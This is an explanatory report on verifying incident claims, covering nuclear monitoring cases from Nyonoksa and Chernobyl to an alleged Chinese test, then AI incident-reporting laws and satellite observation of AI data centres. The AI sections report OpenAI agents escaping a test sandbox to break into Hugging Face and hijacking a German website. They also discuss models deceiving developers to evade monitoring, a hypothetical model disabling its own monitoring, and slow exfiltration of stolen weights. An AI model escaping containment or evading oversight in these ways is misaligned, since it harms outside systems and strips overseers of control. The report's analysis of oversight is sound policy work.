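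The mixture of isotopes detected in June 2020 gave more information about its source. The CTBTO's Stockholm station detected caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103 on 22 and 23 June, and Finnish and Estonian laboratories also found unusual traces that month. Caesium-134 pointed to reactor fuel, and ruthenium-103 showed that the fuel had been in use recently. On 26 June Lassina Zerbo, by then head of the CTBTO, published a map of where the material could have come from in the three days before it was detected. The map covered parts of the Nordic countries, the Baltic states and western Russia.

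The Dutch public health institute said that the material had come from the direction of western Russia. News reports took this to mean that Russia was the source, and the institute had to explain that it had too few measurements to name a country. Russia's nuclear power company said that its two plants in the north-west were working normally. In early July the IAEA concluded that the traces probably came from a reactor that was either operating or under maintenance, when very small releases can happen without an accident. It could not locate the reactor. The laboratories had detected a real release but could not show that any government had failed to report an accident.

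## Missing, altered and disputed readings since 2019

In the cases from 1998 to 2020, analysts had readings they could trust and argued mainly about where the radioactive material had come from. In some events since 2019, readings have been missing, unreliable or disputed. Russian stations stopped sending data when a plume was due to reach them, and data from detectors near Chernobyl showed radiation that was almost certainly not there. In 2026 the United States and China disagreed about whether a tiny seismic signal came from a nuclear test.

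### The stations that stopped after Nyonoksa

On the morning of 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* reports that one seismic and three infrasound stations in the CTBTO's network recorded the explosion. In Severodvinsk, a city of 190,000 people about 25 km away, the dose rate at one monitor rose from a background of about 110 nSv/h to 2,000 nSv/h, then returned to normal by early afternoon. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor.

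Russia then had seven working radionuclide stations in the CTBTO's network, and five of them stopped sending data. Russia's Defence Ministry operated the stations and had also carried out the missile test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*. The arrival times in the table come from a simulation of the plume that the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published on 18 August.

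| Station | Modelled arrival of the plume (UTC) | Stopped sending data | Status on 23 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August, 12:00 | 10 August | Silent |
| Kirov | 11 August, 12:00 | 10 August | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August, 18:00 | 13 August | Silent |
| Bilibino | 15–18 August, if at all | 13 August | Sending again |
| Peleduy | Not published | Not published | Sending again |
| Ussuriysk and Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky | Away from the plume's path | Did not stop | Sending |

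On 20 August, Zerbo announced that the Peleduy and Bilibino stations had resumed transmitting and were also sending the data they had missed. He praised the cooperation of their Russian operators. Meduza reported that Zalesovo had resumed instead of Bilibino.

Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO. He had a legal argument, since the treaty was not in force, but a country's right to withhold data would be irrelevant if the stations had simply lost their connections.

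Meduza suggests that Russia silenced the stations to protect the missile's design. The mixture of radionuclides in the plume could have shown other governments whether the engine contained a reactor, and perhaps something about how it worked. Russia had already acknowledged the explosion, so it would not have silenced the stations to hide the accident itself.

### Could five stations have failed by chance?

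*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. He found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby accident.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each station has one outage of several days a year, at a random time. The chance that a particular station's outage begins within a given ten-day period is 10/365, or about 0.027. The chance that this happens to five of the seven stations is

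21 × 0.027⁵ × 0.973² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in three million. The 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations from seven.

This assumes that the failures were independent. The stations had the same operator and may have shared a data link or a contractor. If they did, a single fault could have stopped all five. If such a fault occurred once in ten years, the chance of one starting in a given ten-day period would be one in 365, about 9,000 times the chance of five separate failures. The calculation rules out a coincidence, but it does not show whether the cause was a shared fault or a decision to withhold the data.

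The timing is better evidence that the stoppages were deliberate. A shared fault would normally stop the stations together, but Zalesovo and Bilibino stopped three days after Dubna and Kirov. The fault would also have had to leave running the two stations that the plume was not going to reach. Bilibino fits this pattern less well, because it stopped at least two days before the plume could have arrived. Someone might have switched it off early as a precaution, or it might have had an ordinary breakdown. Deliberate withholding is still the most likely explanation for the group.

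*What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that Anne Pellegrino, also of the James Martin Center, thought the two stations had probably kept recording data without sending it. If so, the operators had time to look at the data before deciding what to send. Member governments can examine what the stations sent later, but the public cannot.

Withholding data also attracts attention. Jeffrey Lewis, another researcher at the centre, wrote that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification". The missing data made many experts more confident that the accident involved something secret, but did not show what had exploded.

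The best public evidence on that came from Russia's own weather service, Roshydromet. Later in August it listed four radionuclides it had detected in Severodvinsk on the day of the accident: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. All four are products of nuclear fission. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so the fission must have taken place that day. This is hard to reconcile with the official description of an "isotope power source", which Russian state media explained as a battery that uses the heat of radioactive decay and has no chain reaction.

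According to the University of Vienna's page, it is unclear why Roshydromet found only these four isotopes. One possible reason is that they all form from krypton or xenon isotopes with half-lives under a minute, gases that could have escaped from a running reactor while most other fission products stayed in the fuel. But a list without quantities reveals little about the reactor's design, and Roshydromet, a government agency, decided what to include.

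Evidence from abroad was scarce because the wind carried the plume almost entirely over Russian territory. In the simulation, the plume reached the CTBTO's station in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, on 18 August. By then the strontium-91 and barium-139 would have decayed, but more than half of the barium-140 would have remained. Meduza notes that the CTBTO did not report what its stations in Mongolia and northern China had recorded. A Norwegian station outside the CTBTO's network detected a rise, but the wind at Nyonoksa had been blowing away from Norway, so the connection with the accident is weak.

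### The Chernobyl readings of February 2022

Russian troops entered the exclusion zone around Chernobyl on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That evening and the next morning, readings from the zone's gamma detectors rose suddenly. Ukraine's nuclear regulator reported a maximum of 9.46 microsieverts per hour and passed on the monitoring agency's explanation that heavy military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil. The IAEA and much of the press repeated the figure, and many accepted the explanation.

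The readings on the agency's website were much higher. *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil* (Wood, Beresford and colleagues, 2023) reports spikes at 39 of the 66 working detectors. At Ladyzhychi, about 30 km from the power plant, the dose rate was 576 times its normal level. Readings at two detectors reached 93 μSv/h, according to *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl* (Zetter, 2023). A Finnish radiation official told Zetter that more than 100 μSv/h for over 48 hours would normally lead to an evacuation.

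Wood and colleagues tested the dust explanation with a model that deliberately exaggerated the effect. They assumed that vehicles had lifted the top 3 cm of soil everywhere within 50 metres of a detector and kept all of it in the air for an hour. Even this would have raised the reading to no more than 2.2 times its normal level, or three times if the detector stood on a concrete base. The increase is limited because the soil was already irradiating the detector from the ground, and lifting it does not make it more radioactive.

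They also ruled out a leak from the plant. The first detector to spike was about 17 km to the east, and the winds were light. A leak would have produced high readings near the plant first and then at successive detectors downwind. It would also have left radioactive material on the ground, but 55 detectors that came back online between 28 February and 2 March all gave normal readings.

A survey team led by Ukraine's regulator later reached a similar conclusion. It visited places where detectors had recorded spikes and found radiation at about the same level as before the invasion. Its paper, *Preliminary assessment of the radiological consequences of the hostile military occupation* (2023), called the dust theory "barely plausible", according to Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024). The regulator had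 earlier helped to spread that theory.

In one of the two main theories about how the false readings arose, Wood and colleagues suggest that military activity disrupted the wireless signals between the detectors and their base station. A detector in the town of Slavutych, which also had a cable connection, showed no rise. This is weak support for their theory, because the detectors in the zone that recorded no spike were all offline when the highest readings appeared.

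Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who writes the Reversemode blog, argues that someone fabricated the data. He obtained the raw readings and found that groups of seven, nine or eleven detectors had spiked at the same moment, although they were miles apart and detectors between them did not spike. Most returned to normal within two hours. Radio interference would be more likely to lose or scramble messages than to produce orderly groups of believable values, so fabrication seems the better explanation, but nobody has found direct evidence of tampering. Zetter points out that Russia and Ukraine both had access to the system and possible motives, and there is no good public evidence of which, if either, was responsible.

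### Sabotage in Spain, and how to expose bad data

Between March and June 2021, attackers cut the connection between the control centre of Spain's national radioactivity alert network and more than 300 of its 800 sensors, according to a police statement quoted by Gizmodo. Police later arrested two people who had once been responsible for maintaining the system, but did not state a motive, according to The Record's *Spanish police arrest two accused of hacking radioactivity alert system*. Protection against foreign hackers alone may not stop people who, like the suspects, know the network from the inside.

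Spain still had other readings. Its nuclear regulator, CSN, runs separate automatic stations and has access to the networks of four regions, including Catalonia and Valencia. An attacker trying to hide a release would have had to interfere with all of these as well. Separate networks are one of the better defences against sabotage if different people maintain them, though they can look wasteful in ordinary years.

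The quickest way to detect false readings is usually to check whether a real release could have produced them, and the Chernobyl readings failed that test within days. Analysts can then look for a second record of the same event. Chernobyl's detectors kept readings in their own memory, so if someone had changed the published figures on the server, the two records would not match. Some stations also had air filters, which would have shown whether the air contained extra radioactive material.

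Nobody appears to have made these comparisons in time. There were landmines around the filters, Russian soldiers had taken hard drives from the monitoring office, and new readings eventually overwrote those in the detectors' memory. Santamarta believes investigators could still have recovered the stored readings in the second half of 2022. Wood and colleagues could study the spikes partly because SaveEcoBot, a public website, had copied the readings and kept them for about two weeks. They extracted the data on 3 March, shortly before much of it would have disappeared.

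A government that altered readings to hide a real release would be harder to expose, because false normal readings would not stand out as the false spikes did. The government would probably also control the detector's memory, the air filters and access to the ground. Outsiders would need readings from across the border or copies of the original data, such as those EURDEP participants can keep when a provider overwrites its data.

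### Did China test a nuclear weapon in 2020?

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in the western desert. On 6 February the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, responded that its monitoring system had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). He said the system can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

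Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, used only the first part of this statement. He said the CTBTO's finding "fully demonstrates" that the American accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion. The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said its system had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The positions he gave for the two events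 are about 60 km apart.

Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first, on 6 February, was easy to misread. If he had mentioned the two small events then, China would have found it harder to present his words as proof that nothing had happened.

The seismic evidence is ambiguous. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, said the proportions of the different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he thought it could still have been natural. He said he could neither confirm nor deny a test (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

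Dando estimated that an ordinary underground explosion of this magnitude would be equivalent to perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. The United States says that China used decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. According to Dando, this could hide an explosion of hundreds of tonnes, or even a kilotonne. The network might therefore fail to identify some tests above its 500-tonne level.

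How much a lack of detection counts against a test depends on the chance that the network would have detected one:

odds of a test afterwards = odds beforehand × P(no detection if there was a test) ÷ P(no detection if there was no test)

Suppose the network detects 95% of explosions of a certain size and never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the odds that an explosion of that size occurred fall by a factor of 20. For much smaller explosions, of which it detects only 5%, the odds fall by just 5%. China's ambassador treated the CTBTO's finding as equally strong evidence against a test of any size.

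An on-site inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter. But the treaty has to be in force before inspections can take place or members can use its procedure for asking each other to explain suspicious events, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, and it said it was not pursuing ratification, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. The US government is therefore making an accusation while declining to support the treaty that would let inspectors check it. Even if the treaty came into force tomorrow, an inspection would take place more than six years after the event.

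At least the authenticity of the data was not in dispute. Neither China nor the United States hosts the Kazakh station, and NORSAR could assess the signal without relying on either government. This is a considerable advantage over the Nyonoksa and Chernobyl cases, although the signal was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

### Sensors that no government runs

Nearly all the instruments discussed so far belong to governments or depend on their cooperation. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, people in Japan began building an alternative. They had some reason to distrust official information. Within days, the Japanese government gave American forces its forecasts of where radioactive material would spread, but did not publish them until 23 March.

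Volunteers put their own Geiger counters online, and one group raised $33,000 to buy 100 more. In April that group merged into Safecast, a volunteer organisation. Safecast designs portable detectors that record their own position, and it publishes the readings as open data. It had about 900 volunteers by the end of 2016. No government can remove a reading from every copy of such a dataset. When several volunteers measure the same street, comparing their results can expose a faulty detector or an invented value.

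Volunteers mostly measure where they live and travel. Their maps can show differences between streets that a national network with one station every 20 km would miss, but include far fewer readings from forests, mountains and closed military areas. A portable detector also records a place only while someone is there. If nobody measures a street for a year, the map cannot show when radiation rose during that year, and it may miss a short-lived plume. Continuous fixed sensors avoid this problem, but volunteers must keep them powered, connected and in the same position.

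A Geiger counter calibrated with caesium-137 can also give the wrong dose rate for radionuclides that emit radiation at different energies. Some tubes detect beta particles as well as gamma rays, which can inflate the apparent gamma dose close to a contaminated surface. The body of a car shields a detector from some of the radiation from the road, and the detector's height also affects the reading. Researchers have used Safecast data to estimate average dose rates in cities, where many readings help even out random errors but not errors that all the detectors share.

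Citizen networks are therefore a good check on official contamination maps after an accident. They are much less useful for detecting a distant release that a government has hidden, because a Geiger counter is no better than a national dose-rate station at picking up the faint traces that air samplers collect. They also depend on people being free to measure and publish. Hundreds of volunteers could do that in Japan, but it would be very risky near a Russian missile range.

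### Checking radiation claims in wartime

War makes independent readings more valuable and harder to get. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022, and both governments have accused each other of endangering it. The IAEA has kept a small team of experts there since September 2022, so it does not have to rely entirely on either side's account of conditions at the plant, but Russia controls the site where the team works. The detector networks around Ukraine's other nuclear sites have also gone offline at times, according to Wood and colleagues, which makes it harder to compare readings from inside a plant with readings from the surrounding area.

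In 2025 Iran's regulator reported that radiation had not risen outside the bombed sites. The IAEA had to judge this from readings in neighbouring countries, which could not confirm it. An inspector with a handheld detector could have checked the report in an afternoon, but would have needed permission to enter.

A normal reading in wartime is useful only if the detector is known to be working. After the false spikes at Chernobyl, officials may also dismiss a real rise as interference or propaganda. Wood and colleagues recommend combining wired and wireless detectors, so that a single disruption is less likely to affect both.

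### Paying for the monitoring system

A shortage of money also threatens the CTBTO's stations. The organisation's 2026 budget is about $139 million, the same as in 2025, so inflation reduces what it can buy. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full, according to the CTBTO. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support during 2025. The organisation has kept some major equipment running beyond its planned life to postpone replacement costs, but says it cannot keep doing so.

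Members have helped by giving up $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, most of it to keep the stations running. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and urged countries in arrears to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). Others want to spend less. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, published an article objecting to the US contribution of roughly $29 million a year, which is about a fifth of the current budget and would be hard to replace.

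Poor maintenance would also make it easier for a government to withhold data without arousing suspicion. By the same calculation, if the seven Russian stations each had three long outages a year instead of one, the chance of five stopping in a given ten-day period would rise from about one in three million to one in 15,000. That is still unlikely, but it is more than 200 times as likely as before, so a claim of "communication and network issues" would be easier to believe.

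## AI incident reports and what they leave unchecked

Unlike a nuclear accident, an AI incident releases no radiation that other countries can detect, so they depend even more on official reports. Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents to them. Most of these reports come from the company that built the system, and a government that later makes a statement may only be repeating the company's account.

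### Who has to report

The European Union's AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days, and developers must send updates every four weeks until the incident is over (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). Article 73 of the Act separately covers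 high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and directs reports to national authorities.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

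Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model, the developer must report it only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report when a catastrophic risk materialises, which means a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The one kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues quote a slightly broader definition, in which property damage from stolen weights is enough, but it comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers and does not govern the duty to report.

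These thresholds are high. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and later asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

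New York's law defines an incident the same way but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

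China mostly handles AI incidents through its cybersecurity rules. Under national reporting measures in force since November 2025, a company that runs a network has four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace authority. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones. However, the measures apply to damage to networks, systems and data, so they might not cover an AI model that deceived its developer without causing such damage. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for.

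Incidents in AI systems that a government runs may go unreported. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. The Early Notification Convention has a similar gap for nuclear weapons.

### Does any government have to tell another?

Neither these laws nor any treaty requires a government to notify another country of an AI incident. California's officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones, but it is not required to. The closest requirement is in the EU, where a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must notify the Commission.

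A few older rules could apply indirectly. If an AI system caused a nuclear accident or a dangerous outbreak of disease, the state concerned would have to report it, whatever the cause. A general principle of international law also forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible partly because it had not warned British ships about mines in its waters. A government that knew an escaped AI system was attacking computers abroad might have a similar duty to warn. But the principle sets no deadline and does not specify what the warning must contain, and a court would probably consider it only after the damage was done.

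In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to AI agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. Nobody had disclosed the incident before, and none of these laws would have required the American authorities to tell Germany.

### Three ways a report can fail

Another government learns of an incident through official reports only if three things happen in turn:

P(other government learns) = P(developer notices) × P(developer tells its government) × P(that government passes it on)

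Suppose the three steps have probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50%, each given that any earlier steps have happened. The chance that the other government learns of the incident is then 28%, and it would rise only to 35% even if the developer noticed every incident. After a nuclear accident, a sensor abroad may detect the release even if all three steps fail.

**The developer does not notice.** Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under most of these rules, the deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can stay silent for months without breaking the law. The European Commission also warns that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before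 the provider notices anything (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). To deal with this, the EU code requires developers to watch the media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems.

**The developer does not report the incident.** A company may stay silent because the law does not require a report, as in the Hugging Face case, or because it decides to break the law. Disclosure can lead to lawsuits, closer scrutiny and a damaged reputation. California's penalty for not reporting is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, a weak deterrent by itself. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and members of the public can also file reports, but both depend on someone knowing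 what happened inside the company. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

California's emergency office must review developers' incident reports, but it can choose whether to forward them. Before it does, it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. A foreign government could learn from it that something had gone wrong in California, but probably not when, at which company or with which model. By contrast, the IAEA must pass on the information it receives under the Early Notification Convention.

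Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full report might describe an unfixed software flaw that attackers could use. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from comparing the company's account with other evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the California approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. That could make the official account more reliable, at least if the government has enough staff and access, but it would not help a foreign government that doubted the official account.

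### When should an incident trigger an international response?

Recent proposals try to define when an AI incident is serious enough to involve other countries. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments consider making reports mandatory. They also note that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently during testing.

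Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria. Some events would trigger an international response at once, before anyone had confirmed harm. This follows a World Health Organization rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. For other events, the response would depend on how severe the harm was and whether it could spread across borders.

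The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts, held in London in December 2025 as part of the annual Athens Roundtable conference. Its recommendations, which had considerable support at the meeting but were not a consensus, include mandatory reports for severe incidents, voluntary reports for near misses, and secure channels between countries.

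The table shows what evidence the main triggers would require and who is likely to have it.

| Trigger | Proposed in | Evidence needed | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a weapon of mass destruction | Gomez and colleagues | The user's exchanges with the model | The developer |
| Stolen weights | Gomez and colleagues | Access records and network logs | The developer and its cloud provider |
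| Loss of control | Gomez and colleagues; Somani and colleagues call for criteria | Test results and monitoring of the running model | The developer |
| Several incidents with the same cause | Gomez and colleagues | Comparable records from several companies | No single organisation |
| Severe harm | Gomez and colleagues; The Future Society | Proof of the harm, and that AI contributed to it | Victims and local authorities for the harm, often the developer for the cause |
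| Near miss | Gomez and colleagues; The Future Society, as a voluntary report | Knowledge of a failure that did little or no damage | The developer, or whoever found the failure |

Developers hold most of the evidence for the triggers that are meant to work before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues recognise this and argue for mandatory reporting because developers see the early danger but have the least incentive to report it. That is a good argument for a legal duty, but a duty does not give anyone else a way to check whether developers have met it.

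When Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, the result was an international response for five, a lesser alert for two and no action for three. One of the alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. Outside researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, so the evidence did not depend on the company. Some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them (Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*).

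### Is a nuclear accident a good comparison?

The best argument for the comparison is that harm from AI can cross borders quickly. Participants at the Athens Roundtable pointed out that a company in one country may develop a model, run it on computers in another, and cause an incident in a third. The third country may be unable to stop the system or even find out where it is running. An early warning would give that country time to change passwords, block traffic or repair the flaw the system was exploiting, just as a nuclear warning gives people time to shelter. On this view, a treaty could require prompt notice before countries have solved the problem of detection, as the Early Notification Convention did.

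The main objection to checking AI incidents this way is that they may leave no evidence abroad. A reactor's plume spreads whether or not anyone reports the accident, so a government that hides one risks being found out by its neighbours, which gives it a reason to be honest. That risk is much smaller for many AI incidents, because an AI system may send no data across a border and its operator can often delete the records.

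Reactors are also large, few and in known places. Anyone with enough computing power can run an AI model whose weights are public, and Somani and colleagues warn that people may modify such models without any oversight. If nobody in a country was able to notice an incident, its government could honestly report that it knew of none.

The comparison is therefore much more useful for designing a duty to notify than for enforcing one. The rules on infectious disease may be a better precedent for enforcement. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization can consider reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources, and ask the government involved to verify them. A similar rule for AI would let an international body act on a report from a victim or a researcher, even if the developer's government had said nothing.

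### Evidence outside the developer's control

How much anyone could check depends on the kind of incident.

An **attack on outside computers** leaves the most evidence. The victim has its own logs, and the companies that carry the traffic may have records too. The developer cannot delete these records, and its government cannot either if the victim is in another country. This makes such an attack the closest AI equivalent to a radioactive plume. But a victim may see only that someone broke in, not which model did it or who was running it. Hugging Face recognised that its attacker was probably an AI agent but did not know at first that the agent belonged to OpenAI.

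**Stolen model weights** are harder to detect from outside, because a thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over two hours. A network operator might notice such a burst, even if its contents were encrypted. But a thief could spread the transfer over a month at about 3 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a video stream, or an employee could carry the weights out on a drive. Outsiders might later recognize the stolen model because it behaves like the original, but the thief has every reason to keep it private.

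In cases of **misuse by a customer**, the evidence is often split between the developer, which has the customer's account and exchanges with the model, and the victims and police, who can see the harm. In one case studied by Gomez and colleagues, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin but could not confirm that AI had played a part. An outside check is easier if the product of the misuse is public. When users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, the research group AI Forensics could estimate a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. If the customer runs an open-weight model on private computers, the developer may have no records.

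A **loss of control confined to internal systems** leaves almost no evidence that outsiders can check. Suppose a model disables its own monitoring and runs unauthorised work on the developer's computers for a week, but never connects to the internet. No victim has logs, and no outside network carries the traffic. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and perhaps that it is busy, but not that the work inside it is unauthorised. Other governments would have to rely on an employee who speaks out or an outside evaluator whom the developer has let in. SB 53 can require developers to report this kind of incident before anyone is hurt, but it is also the kind for which outsiders are least able to tell whether a developer has done so.

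## Observing AI data centres from outside

Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all the electricity these chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. A government can stay silent about a large AI project, but it would have trouble hiding the data centre's power lines and cooling equipment from foreign satellites, which are the closest physical counterpart to a radiation station across the border.

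Analysts describe a data centre by its IT power, the electricity its computers can draw, in megawatts (MW). They often count its chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

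### Satellite images

The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation as the features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. The cooling units are the most informative, because their capacity has to match the heat from the chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

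Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The 10 MW threshold may be optimistic, since Epoch says its own database leaves out many sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

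Free satellite images are frequent but only sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm, and analysing them adds delay. In November 2026 Epoch published a study of a Chinese site that relied partly on images from 18 August. A delay of more than two months is short enough for following construction but too long for checking an incident that lasts a week.

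Infrared images measure surface temperature, so they can help show whether a finished site is running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate both visible and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible and available in under a year, but doubt that either can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. That doubt now looks too pessimistic for large sites, because AI servers use much more power than ordinary servers and their buildings therefore need far more cooling.

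Satellite images let outsiders check official statements about data centres, and have already contradicted some. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

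A state could try to hide a site underground, inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or on the seabed. Teague and colleagues find that the heat from an underwater site would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much easier to notice, because it requires specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships that others can track. Repairs underwater would also be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and fixing such faults often means unplugging something by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

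### Electricity and permits

In the United States, data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often gives the number and power of the generators. These records can appear before construction starts, and the smallest site they cover depends on local rules. But plans change, many countries publish much less, and a government could keep a secret project out of public records.

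Permits are more useful alongside images. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, and xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained. A foreign government could have counted the turbines by satellite, without permission to fly over the site.

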